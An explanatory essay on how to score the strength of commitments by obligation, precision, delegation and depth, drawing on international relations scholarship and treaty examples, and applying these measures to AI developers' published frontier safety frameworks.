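# Obligation, Precision and Delegation: How to Score the Strength of a Commitment

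## What the three dimensions measure

In the study of international relations, legalization is the degree to which an arrangement has the features of law. Researchers measure it on three dimensions. Obligation is how strongly a text binds the party that wrote or signed it. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or monitoring bodies, have to interpret, apply, monitor or add to the rules. A trade treaty with detailed duties and a tribunal that hears complaints scores high on all three, while a summit communiqué that states only general aims scores low.

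*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defined the three dimensions in a special issue of *International Organization* on law in world politics, published in the summer of 2000. The five scholars of law and politics who wrote it wanted a way to compare international agreements. They were thinking mainly of states, but their definition of obligation covers "states or other actors", so the scales can also be used for promises that companies make.

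### The problem in 2000

The special issue began from the puzzle of why international law had advanced much further in some areas than in others. Its *Introduction*, by Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, listed legal actions from 1999. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, a war crimes tribunal had indicted the sitting president of Yugoslavia, and the new Law of the Sea Tribunal had ordered Japan to stop fishing for southern bluefin tuna for the rest of the year. By contrast, no precise legal rules governed exchange rates, the UN climate convention imposed only vague obligations, and many Asian governments had rejected legalized institutions outright.

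Neither discipline was well placed to explain the difference. Many political scientists assumed that real law needs a sovereign who can enforce it by coercion. Almost no international institution meets that standard, so they tended to disregard international law. Legal scholars followed the new courts closely, but according to Goldstein and colleagues, they seldom asked why governments had set up tribunals in some fields and not others. Asking only whether something counts as law addressed neither gap. Abbott and colleagues wanted a definition with a few attributes that an observer could identify, each important enough that a change in it would influence the behaviour under study. They called the result a working definition and did not try to settle whether international law is "really" law.

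The three dimensions draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's division of a legal system into primary rules, which tell people what to do or not to do, and secondary rules, which govern how people make, change and apply the primary ones. Precision describes primary rules. Obligation describes them too, but it also depends on secondary rules, because a commitment counts as law only if the wider system recognizes it as law. Delegation depends most heavily on secondary rules, since a court needs rules about what it may decide.

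### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation, in the article's terms, means that a rule or commitment legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its conduct by the standards and methods of international law, and often by those of domestic law too. Coercion, courtesy between states and morality can also make a government feel that it must act, but Abbott and colleagues treated these as different in kind from legal obligation. A legally bound state must perform in good faith even when its preferences change, a principle that lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). A state injured by a breach may claim reparation. In a legal dispute, a government must argue from the rule's text, purpose and history and the admissible exceptions, and can no longer simply appeal to its interests.

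A precise rule specifies what an actor must do in given circumstances, which narrows the room for reasonable interpretation. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise. "Do not drive recklessly" is much less precise, because it leaves a court to decide afterwards, on the facts, what counted as reckless. Where a text contains many rules, precision also requires that they fit together without contradiction. Domestic legal systems can tolerate much vagueness because they have courts and agencies to fill it in. Such bodies are rarer internationally, and the parties a vague norm is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. For that reason, Abbott and colleagues considered precision an especially significant mark of legalization between states.

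Delegation means that the parties have empowered third parties to implement the agreement's rules, interpret them in particular cases, settle disputes and sometimes add new rules. These third parties are most obviously courts, but they can also be administrative bodies such as the World Bank. The Bank has issued detailed policies on environmental assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples, which bind a borrowing government once they are part of its loan agreement. Its Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after private complaints. Delegation has separate lists of indicators for settling disputes and making rules because the two jobs are so different.

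Each dimension is a matter of degree and, at least conceptually, can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet delegates almost no authority. In practice, some combinations are rare. For example, parties almost never give a court real powers under a text they do not regard as binding.

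The dimensions also affect one another's meaning. A vague rule gives wide discretion to whoever interprets it, whether that is the state or a court. At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each offence because it wanted to limit the judges' discretion.

### The eight types

Abbott and colleagues divide each continuum into high and low, which gives eight combinations. The examples below are some of theirs.

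| Type | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | Antitrust articles of the European Economic Community (EEC) |
| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on ozone |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21 |
| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention |
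| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank and other UN specialized agencies |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of Seven; balance of power |

In 2000, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property was close to the ideal type of full legalization. Its rules were binding and very detailed, and member states could take disputes to panels and then to an appellate tribunal. The EEC's antitrust rules, Articles 85 and 86 of the Treaty of Rome, differed in being mostly imprecise. They named a few forbidden practices, such as fixing prices, and otherwise relied on a general standard against agreements that distort competition. The European courts and regulators then spent decades developing that standard into a detailed body of law. "The Concept of Legalization" therefore treats many arrangements of this kind as virtually equal to fully legalized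 ones, because strong delegation can produce the precision that the drafters left out.

Two ozone agreements show why a single score would lose information. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general or only encouraged the parties to act. The Montreal Protocol, signed two years later, set precise and elaborate binding rules but, like the convention, delegated no significant authority. Recording only whether the parties had signed a treaty would miss the change in precision.

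The cases with low obligation are more mixed. Agenda 21, the plan for sustainable development that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio summit, sets out elaborate norms on many subjects, but its drafters clearly did not intend to bind anyone, and relatively weak UN agencies oversee it. States have delegated discretionary judgement under broad principles to the World Bank and similar agencies, so the table marks this delegation, which is administrative rather than judicial, as moderate. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 came out of a conference on security and cooperation in Europe. The participating states specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations, which signalled that international law did not govern it. Technical standards belong in the same row, since firms and governments follow them without legal compulsion as long as they expect others to do the same. The last row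 contains spheres of influence and the balance of power, which have rules of practice but are not really legal institutions. Below it, the table lists anarchy only as an ideal type, because even the harshest international politics presupposes rules about who is sovereign.

The order of the rows is rough, and the authors asked readers to take it "indicatively, not as a strict ordering". The coding into two values is also rough. The authors describe the Helsinki Final Act as "moderately precise" in their text, but their table codes its precision as high. The Vienna Convention scores high on obligation because it is a treaty, although most of its individual provisions oblige the parties to very little.

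### Hard and soft law

Hard law here means an arrangement that is high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. The model is a national statute. When the US Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, the law binds residents, states the limit and leaves courts and agencies to apply it. Soft law covers the many arrangements between hard law and no legalization. The boundary between hard and soft law is loose. The Montreal Protocol delegates too little to meet the definition of hard law, but Abbott and colleagues wrote that law of its type remains "quite hard".

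The term "soft" may confuse readers with legal training. An international lawyer would class the Vienna Ozone Convention as binding law without hesitation, but it is soft on the 2000 scheme because it scores high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. The label "soft" therefore shows that a commitment is weak on at least one dimension, but not which one.

A low score does not make an agreement second-rate. Vague wording in a treaty is usually deliberate, and governments often prefer softer forms where they still contest the norms or guard their autonomy closely. Softer agreements are easier to reach, and they leave room to adjust when nobody yet knows how a problem will develop. Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argued that greater legalization can even backfire in trade, because exact and binding rules show protectionist groups what they stand to lose and so help them organize.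 Soft commitments can also become binding later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, but later covenants turned much of it into treaty obligations.

### What the definition leaves out

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left some things out of their definition of legalization, including a rule's substance and therefore its stringency. A treaty and a conference declaration that disclaims all legal force could have exactly the same content and still differ greatly in legalization. A state could therefore get the highest score on every dimension for a binding, exact, court-supervised promise to do what it already does. A sweeping promise to give up something valuable would score near the bottom if the text disclaimed legal force, was vague and named no one to interpret it.

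The definition also leaves out whether governments comply with the rules, though it covers delegation to courts and agencies. Compliance is excluded because, if it were part of what "highly legalized" means, nobody could test whether legalization increases it. "The Concept of Legalization" also takes no position on whether legalization is growing overall, and it does not hold that more legalization is better.

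They warned that none of the dimensions "can be fully operationalized", and that this was even more true of the full spectrum. Operationalizing a concept means stating a procedure that different observers could use to measure it and get the same answer. The paper instead lists indicators, ordered from high to low, and describes some of the techniques drafters use to strengthen or weaken each element. A researcher who turns those lists into points on a numerical scale is adding their own assumptions about how far apart the levels are and which level a borderline text belongs to.

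### The objection that the concept is too narrow

The best-known criticism came a year later in *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (Finnemore and Toope, 2001), which called the definition "unnecessarily narrow". Finnemore and Toope saw law as a broad social phenomenon, rooted in the practices and beliefs of societies, and argued that the special issue had reduced it to treaties, tribunals and formal procedure. They suggested that "legal bureaucratization" would be a more accurate name for what it studied. The problem is clearest with customary law, the rules that grow out of the consistent practice of states. Much of the law on self-defence and state responsibility is customary, and a method that starts from negotiated texts can easily miss it.

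Finnemore and Toope also asked why these three features were chosen and no others. They pointed to areas of international law that are imprecise but have strong records of influence and compliance, such as the division of maritime boundaries, which often rests on "equity". Heavy delegation does not seem essential either, since human rights law outside Europe works without compulsory courts. They also objected that nobody had worked out how the dimensions affect one another. Greater precision may reduce obligation if it deters states that would have joined a looser regime, and a court with delegated power may replace a clear rule with a vague one.

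Finnemore and Toope criticized the account of obligation most sharply. "The Concept of Legalization" (2000) explains legal obligation by the legal norms, procedures and discourse it brings into play. They thought this was circular because it describes the effects of obligation without saying where obligation comes from. They argued that it comes from legitimacy, which a formally binding rule can lack. In their view, people feel bound by law when its rules are general, clear, public, stable and possible to follow, when officials act in line with them, and when those subject to the law have had a part in making it.

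Abbott and colleagues answer part of the charge of circularity in a footnote to their article. They take the authority of the international legal system as given and say they are measuring only whether states accept a particular rule as a legal one. This is a coherent thing to measure, but it means that an obligation score reflects a rule's formal status, not how strongly a government feels bound by it.

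The critics also had evidence from the special issue itself, in which Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink studied three areas of human rights in Latin America: torture, disappearances and democratic government. Compliance was lowest on torture, the most legalized area, and highest on democratic government, the least legalized. Finnemore and Toope thought that such a result should have led the framers to rethink the concept. But the definition of legalization deliberately excludes compliance, so poor compliance cannot refute it, and this separation allowed Lutz and Sikkink to make their comparison. Their finding does give reason not to assume that a high score predicts compliance, although three areas in one region are too few to disprove it.

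The editors of the special issue replied in *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, 2001), remarking that criticizing other people's concepts is much easier than applying new ones. They summarized the criticisms as too much attention to formal constraints, too little connection with wider ideas of law, too strong a commitment to strategic explanations of politics and no theory of what generates obligation. They answered that their critics had not produced a coherent alternative with the breadth those critics wanted. They had thought their own argument was already "dynamic" and "process-oriented", and they looked forward to a research programme that would test the critics' many empirical claims.

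The editors have the stronger argument for someone who has to score documents. A scorer can tell from a text whether it disclaims legal force or names an arbitrator, but legitimacy in the critics' sense depends on how people regard the rule and how it came about, and much of that is not in the text. The critics' examples are still valid, though, and they limit what the scores can be taken to show. The maritime boundary rules would score poorly on precision, yet they have shaped how states negotiate. In *Law, Legalization and Politics*, Abbott and Snidal (2012), two of the original five, regretted that the quarrel between rationalists, who explain politics by actors' interests, and constructivists, who stress shared ideas and norms, had broken out again where law and international relations meet. They warned that scholars who use only one approach lose the ability to understand how law, legalization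 and politics affect one another over time.

### What a safety framework is

A company's own policy is a harder case than a treaty. A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will evaluate its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if they are dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published one by the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies clause by clause.

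Most of the frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, most often by helping someone build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger becomes serious. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models, and any model that reaches the threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Others restrict what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the framework may require the developer to hold back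 release or stop development.

METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements. All twelve covered safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave a timetable for evaluations, and nine stated conditions for halting deployment. Eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven covered drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, so that the results do not understate the danger.

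Such a count shows only whether a clause is present, and clauses under the same heading can differ a great deal. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently" reduced the associated risks, and requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level of risk if Meta cannot mitigate that risk. Amazon's promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. xAI's sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

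Each of the twelve frameworks is a unilateral commitment, a promise by one party that no state or rival company signed. The international legal system, which the 2000 article could take for granted, does not back these promises, but some domestic law now does. California's Senate Bill 53 provides that a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define measurable tiers of risk. The California statute leaves developers to describe their own thresholds, and all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision.

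## Choosing the unit of text and separating depth from legal form

A scorer first has to choose the unit of text. The same text can be scored as one document, a few dozen provisions or several hundred sentences, and the results can differ a good deal. The scorer then has to decide whether to measure how demanding the rules are, which the definition of legalization leaves out. Finding out whether a promise requires its author to change course takes a separate score, usually called depth.

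### The document, the provision and the sentence

Many researchers treat a whole agreement as one case. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) introduced a dataset built on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders identified the problems behind each agreement, such as incentives to cheat or uncertainty about what other parties were doing. A separate group answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's design, so that coders' views of the problem could not bias how they recorded it. The whole agreement is a suitable unit here because Koremenos wanted to explain why states facing a given problem design their agreement as they do, and the problem belongs to the agreement as a whole.

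Her method keeps hundreds of separate answers for each agreement, detail that a single grade for the whole document would lose. For example, the main undertakings of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 are in its first six articles. The first three are fairly exact. Nuclear-armed states must not hand over nuclear weapons, other states must not make or acquire them, and those states must accept international inspection. The next three are loose. The parties undertake to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology, to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

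Suppose a scorer rates how exactly each of the six articles defines the required conduct, on a scale from 1 to 3, and gives the first three a 3 and the others a 1. The average is 2, which is not the score of any article. It also hides which states have the exact duties. Two of the three exact articles apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the promise to negotiate disarmament, which matters most for the states that have them, scores only a 1. The parties have argued about that imbalance for decades.

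An average can also hide an empty provision. If a company's policy has nine exact rules about testing, each scored 3, and a tenth rule, scored 0, about what the company will do when a test goes badly, the policy still averages 2.7 out of 3. Abbott and colleagues designed scales that can show how legalization varies between portions of one text, and cited John King Gamble's internal analysis of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as an example.

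The sentence is the easiest unit to mark out, and a computer can do it, but a sentence often doesn't correspond to a single promise. "The company will test each model before release and publish the results" contains two promises, since the company could run the tests without publishing the results. One promise can also be spread across several sentences, as when a firm rule appears in one paragraph and its exception three pages later. Someone scoring sentence by sentence would record a strong commitment and a separate, harmless permission, although together they make one conditional promise. Counting sentences also gives extra weight to wordy drafting.

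For most purposes the provision is the best unit, provided the scorer reads it together with its conditions, exceptions and definitions, wherever in the document they are. A practical test is to split a passage if its author could keep one part and break the other. Two scorers will sometimes divide a text differently, so they need to agree on a list of provisions before scoring. Legal status is an exception because it usually comes from the document as a whole. The disclaimer in the Helsinki Final Act, for example, covers every clause. A scorer can therefore record legal status once, apply it to each provision, and score wording, precision and depth one provision at a time.

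### Legality, substance and structure

*Form and Substance in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2005), most clearly separates what a text demands from how firmly it binds. It distinguishes an agreement's legality (whether it is legally binding) from its substance (the policy changes it requires). Some agreements require deep changes, while others only ratify the status quo. Raustiala treats structure, the arrangements for monitoring the parties and dealing with noncompliance, as a further feature. His word "form" covers both legality and structure, while legal form in the narrower sense is legality alone.

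Raustiala treated substance and structure as matters of degree, but legality as a yes-or-no question. He cited the lawyer Jan Klabbers, who took from David Hume the idea that half rights and half obligations are absurd in law. On this view, loose wording does not make a binding text less binding. US statutes also contain loose duties, such as the National Environmental Policy Act's requirement to use "all practicable means" to improve federal programmes, and they are still law. Abbott and colleagues instead graded obligation from high to low and counted wording as part of it. A scorer can use both approaches by recording legal status and strength of wording in separate columns.

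Raustiala did not include precision among his main criteria. He argued that exact rules are not inherently better and that the importance of precision depends on the structure of review, especially where an institution will work out the details later. The European antitrust rules support his argument. The argument is weaker for a policy that a company writes for itself, because often no institution will supply the missing detail.

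He also warned that depth differs from one party to another. Working it out for each state means studying that state's policies closely, which he called "enormously, even paralyzingly complicated". Powerful states tend to shape agreements to their liking, so an overall depth score usually hides deeper commitments by weak states and shallower ones by strong states. Depth is easier to score for a unilateral commitment than for a treaty because there is only one author to study.

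One of Raustiala's examples, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in May 2002, shows why depth and legal form need separate scores. A White House fact sheet he quotes described it as a new, legally binding treaty that "codifies the deep reductions" the two presidents had already announced. The cuts were large compared with the existing arsenals, but both governments had announced they would make them anyway, so the treaty added legal form and little depth.

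### Why a good compliance record can mislead

The idea of depth as a departure from what would have happened anyway comes from an argument about compliance. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes found that states generally keep their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They concluded that breaches mostly come from unclear texts, a lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and proposed openness, technical help and better ways to settle disputes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion.

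They explained the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States also choose which commitments to take on, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break.

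Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires states to do and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they proposed estimating it from the situation when the parties signed or by projecting the trend before that date. They acknowledged that both estimates are crude, and that the measure makes cooperation look shallower than it is in fields where there was little to gain from cooperating.

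A simple model of two trading countries shows why depth should affect compliance. Without a treaty, each country sets a tariff of 100 percent. Under a treaty, both cut their tariffs by the same proportion, but each would gain in any single period by secretly keeping its own tariff high. The threat that the other side will raise its tariffs again for some number of periods deters cheating. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment. With future gains discounted at 5 percent interest, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the relationship explains how states that dislike punishing one another could end up with shallow treaties and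 excellent compliance.

The record on arms control partly fits. SALT II, the US–Soviet agreement of 1979, required significant reductions in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40 percent. Total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on each bomber, could grow by 50 to 70 percent. A scorer who read only the clause on launchers would call SALT II deep. By contrast, the naval treaty that the great powers concluded in Washington after the First World War was highly ambitious, and all the parties broke it. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

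Downs and colleagues also judged the Montreal Protocol shallow, although it scores high on obligation and precision. Most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler had concluded that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were already prepared to make. That judgement concerns the original 1987 text. From 1990 the parties replaced its partial cuts with complete phase-outs, so a scorer has to state which version a depth score describes.

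The START treaty is some evidence against this view, because it cut the strategic nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues conceded that some deep agreements lack strong enforcement, but doubted that START was as deep as it looked, because the baseline came from the behaviour of a Soviet political system that had since disappeared. Their doubt is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to refute, since choosing a different baseline can make a critic's deep treaty look shallow. A scorer can guard against this by fixing the baseline before looking at the compliance record.

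### Four promises by a paper mill

A hypothetical paper mill shows how depth and legal form can be scored separately. The mill discharges 100 tonnes of waste a year into a river and has already ordered equipment that will cut this to 90 tonnes by 2030, whatever it promises. It could set a limit in a court-enforceable contract with the city downstream or in a public statement that disclaims legal force. If both documents use the same wording, the comparison isolates legal form.

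| Provision | Where it stands | Legal form | Cut required beyond the expected 90 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The mill will discharge at most 40 tonnes in 2030." | Contract | Binding | 50 tonnes (deep) |
| B. "The mill will discharge at most 95 tonnes in 2030." | Contract | Binding | None (shallow) |
| C. "The mill will discharge at most 40 tonnes in 2030." | Public statement | Not binding | 50 tonnes (deep) |
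| D. "The mill will discharge at most 95 tonnes in 2030." | Public statement | Not binding | None (shallow) |

How B and D look depends on the baseline. A limit of 95 tonnes requires a cut of 5 tonnes from today's 100, but it is 5 tonnes above the mill's trend.

Suppose the mill discharges 70 tonnes in 2030. It has kept B and D and broken A and C. If it had made only promise B, its compliance would be perfect, but none of the improvement would be due to the promise. If it had made only promise A, it would be in breach of contract, even though it discharged 20 tonnes less than expected and the promise might be part of the reason. Ranking the promises by compliance alone would put B above A.

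Adding the two scores together also hides the difference between B and C. With one point for depth and one for legal form, A gets 2, D gets 0, and B and C tie at 1. But the city would complain about B because it will probably never need the enforceable right it has, and about C because it cannot take the demanding promise to court.

### How trade scholars scored content and firmness

Trade agreements supplied a large set of texts on which to try this separation. In *Beyond the WTO?*, Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir (2010) studied the preferential agreements (those that give members better terms than outsiders) that the European Community (EC) and the United States had made with other countries. They first sorted each agreement's provisions by content into 52 subject areas, 14 within the WTO's mandate and 38 outside it, such as labour standards and environmental protection. They then judged whether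 each obligation was legally enforceable, according to how clearly the text specified it.

The two steps produced opposite rankings. EC agreements contained almost four times as many provisions outside the WTO's mandate as US agreements, but the US agreements contained more enforceable ones, so at most about a quarter of the EC's provisions of this kind can have been enforceable. Horn and colleagues called the surplus "legal inflation". Counting subjects alone would have greatly overstated the EC's ambition.

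Neither step measures quite what Raustiala or Downs had in mind. The first step records coverage, so a clause on competition policy counts the same whether the partner country has to write a new law or already has one. The second step tests enforceability, but all these provisions stood in binding agreements, so the test separated clear duties from vague ones and is closer to a measure of precision than of legal form.

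The Design of Trade Agreements dataset (DESTA) comes closer to scoring the strength of the content. *The Design of International Trade Agreements* (Dür, Baccini and Elsig, 2014) introduced it with 587 agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Its main index of depth runs from 0 to 7. An agreement earns one point if it aims to remove nearly all tariffs, and one for substantive provisions in each of six other areas: services, investment, standards, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. For services, a duty to treat foreign providers like domestic ones earns the point, but a stated wish to open markets does not. A second measure uses a statistical model to estimate a single underlying level of depth from 48 variables.

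DESTA's index is easy to reproduce, but it gives a procurement clause the same weight as the removal of nearly all tariffs. Because it gives no points for merely aspirational provisions, its score for content also partly reflects how firmly the text is worded. It uses "depth" in the sense common among trade economists, meaning how far an agreement reaches into domestic regulation, so a country that opened its services market years earlier scores as high as one that must overhaul its laws. DESTA can show that one agreement covers more than another, but researchers still need a baseline to measure how much an agreement changed a particular government's policies.

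### Kyoto, Paris and the supposed trade-off

Scoring depth and legal form separately lets us ask how they are related. A common claim is that states trade one for the other, accepting demanding promises in nonbinding texts and weaker ones in binding texts. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, describes form and substance as "intimately linked". The lawyer Oscar Schachter wrote in 1977 that states may be able to conclude a nonbinding agreement when they cannot achieve a binding treaty. Raustiala added that states facing especially deep commitments are the least likely to join.

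Enforcement of trade rules became stronger as commitments deepened, which seems to contradict the claim that states shy away from making demanding commitments binding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper commitments and created the WTO in the 1990s, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues took this as evidence that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. In Raustiala's terms, though, their evidence links substance to structure, so both claims could be true.

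Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries accepted binding limits for 2008 to 2012 that were meant to bring their combined emissions at least 5 percent below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no numerical limits. The binding limits varied widely in depth. The United States was to cut emissions by 7 percent and Canada by 6 percent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Iceland could increase by 10 percent. Russian emissions had already dropped by roughly a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so Russia's limit was binding but required no cuts. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011.

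The Paris Agreement of 2015 is also a treaty, so a scorer who works with whole documents would record no difference in legal form between the two. The difference appears in the individual provisions. Every party must prepare and submit a national target and renew it every five years, but none has a legal duty to reach the target, and even the sentence on economy-wide cuts by developed countries uses "should". Almost every government joined, including the United States, which has since left twice.

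The comparison between Kyoto and Paris fits the claim about participation, since the looser form brought in countries that had refused binding limits or never faced them. It is much harder to tell whether the promises also became deeper. Paris's shared aim of keeping warming well below 2°C is more demanding than Kyoto's 5 percent cut, but the national targets have no common baseline. Indonesia's first target, for example, was to stay 29 percent below its own projection of business-as-usual emissions in 2030, so a higher projection would have made the same emissions look like a deeper cut. Under Kyoto, shallow and deep limits also shared one legal form. Comparing two treaties adopted eighteen years apart, with very different memberships, cannot show how much of the change was due to form.

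Governments may not weigh the two so neatly. In *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, Hyvarinen reports research by the legal scholar Jean Galbraith, which found that legal form often matters more than substance and that states do not act rationally when negotiating and ratifying treaties. Hyvarinen found the research convincing but was not sure that all of it applied to climate talks.

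A larger test would need many nonbinding texts, because a researcher who samples only registered treaties misses the demanding promises that governments kept out of binding form, and so cannot tell whether they traded legal form for depth. Nonbinding texts are hard to collect because the UN's treaty register contains almost none of them. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2022) is the first empirical study of such agreements by the United States, and it uses two new databases that together hold more than 3,000.

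## Scoring obligation by legal status

Nonbinding agreements, like those in the two US databases, rank at the bottom of the obligation scale. Abbott and colleagues listed six indicator levels, from an unconditional duty that the parties clearly intended as law down to an explicit denial of any legal intent. They did not number the levels, so the table below adds numbers, with 6 as the highest.

| Level | Indicator | Example |
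|---|---|---|
| 6 | Unconditional duty, with language and other signs of intent to be legally bound | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 24: an embassy's archives are inviolable at any time and in any place |
| 5 | Political treaty with implicit conditions | Treaties that states expect one another to abandon if interests or circumstances change |
| 4 | Reservations, contingent duties and escape clauses | UN climate convention; withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties |
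| 3 | Hortatory duties | International Monetary Fund's Article IV: a duty to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
| 2 | Norms adopted without law-making authority; recommendations and guidelines | Rio Declaration; OECD Guidelines on Multinational Enterprises |
| 1 | Explicit denial of legal intent | Helsinki Final Act; Forest Principles of 1992 |

### Reading the six levels

Article 24 scores at the top level partly because its wording is unconditional and partly because of the treaty it belongs to. The treaty requires signature and ratification, provides for registration with the United Nations, is called a convention and sets out its relation to older customary rules. Each formality is a sign that the parties meant to create law.

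A political treaty (level 5) can have the same formalities as a level 6 treaty. It is weaker because of a shared expectation that nobody wrote down, so a scorer who works from documents alone will usually give it a 6. Scoring a treaty at 5 requires outside evidence, such as what governments said about it when they signed. Without such evidence, it is better to leave level 5 unused.

Level 4 includes provisions of very different strength. The climate convention requires measures to limit greenhouse gases, but only after each party has considered its own priorities and circumstances. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict some civil rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", but the exceptions are exact and a court supervises their use. The Limited Test Ban Treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme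 interests. The human rights clause constrains a government far more than the test ban clause does.

Whether a text falls at level 3 or level 2 depends more on its source than on how firmly it is worded. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges a party only "to take steps" towards the full realization of the rights it lists, but it falls at level 3 because it is a treaty. Many UN General Assembly declarations state norms in unconditional language, but they fall at level 2 because the Assembly has no general legislative power.

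Levels 6, 5, 2 and 1 depend mainly on the legal status of the whole document, while levels 4 and 3 depend on the wording of a clause in a document that is already binding. The document's status sets the highest level its clauses can reach, and conditions and weak wording lower the level of individual clauses.

### What binding status adds

When a commitment is legally binding, a state injured by a breach has legal remedies. Suppose police in one country raid a foreign embassy and carry off its files. The injured state may bring a legal claim without showing that any official meant to break the treaty. The host must return the files if it can, pay for material loss if it cannot, and apologize for injury that money does not repair. If the host refuses, the injured state may withdraw an equivalent benefit or suspend aid, as long as its response is proportionate.

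The host state also has legal defences, including consent, self-defence and necessity, and a fundamental change of circumstances may release it from the treaty altogether. These defences make the obligation more flexible, but they also reinforce it, because a government that pleads necessity accepts that it needs an excuse for not complying.

A government that complains about a breach of the Forest Principles can appeal to shared norms and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues conceded that researchers still had to find out how much the lack of a legal claim matters in practice when no strong third party is involved. As indirect evidence that it matters, they noted that governments take great care over the form of their agreements and so evidently believe it makes a difference.

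The 2000 article also notes that significant agreements between states are presumed binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. By contrast, an American court will usually read a corporate policy as a statement of intention unless something else gives it legal force.

### Promises with no other party

All of these tools require someone to whom the duty is owed. A safety framework has no such party, so most signs of a level 6 text cannot appear in it. Applied literally, the scale would put every framework at level 1 or 2.

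A state's one-sided promise can be legally binding. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France's atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but during 1974 its president and ministers announced in a communiqué, at press conferences, on television and at the UN General Assembly that the atmospheric tests would end after that summer's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of 20 December 1974, the Court found that these statements legally bound France, and it held by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to decide.

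The Court reasoned that a state binds itself when it makes a public declaration and intends to be bound by it. Other states need not offer anything in return, accept the promise or even reply. Like treaty law, the rule rests on good faith. Because other governments could rely on the French statements, the Court would not read them as leaving France "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". It also held that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly.

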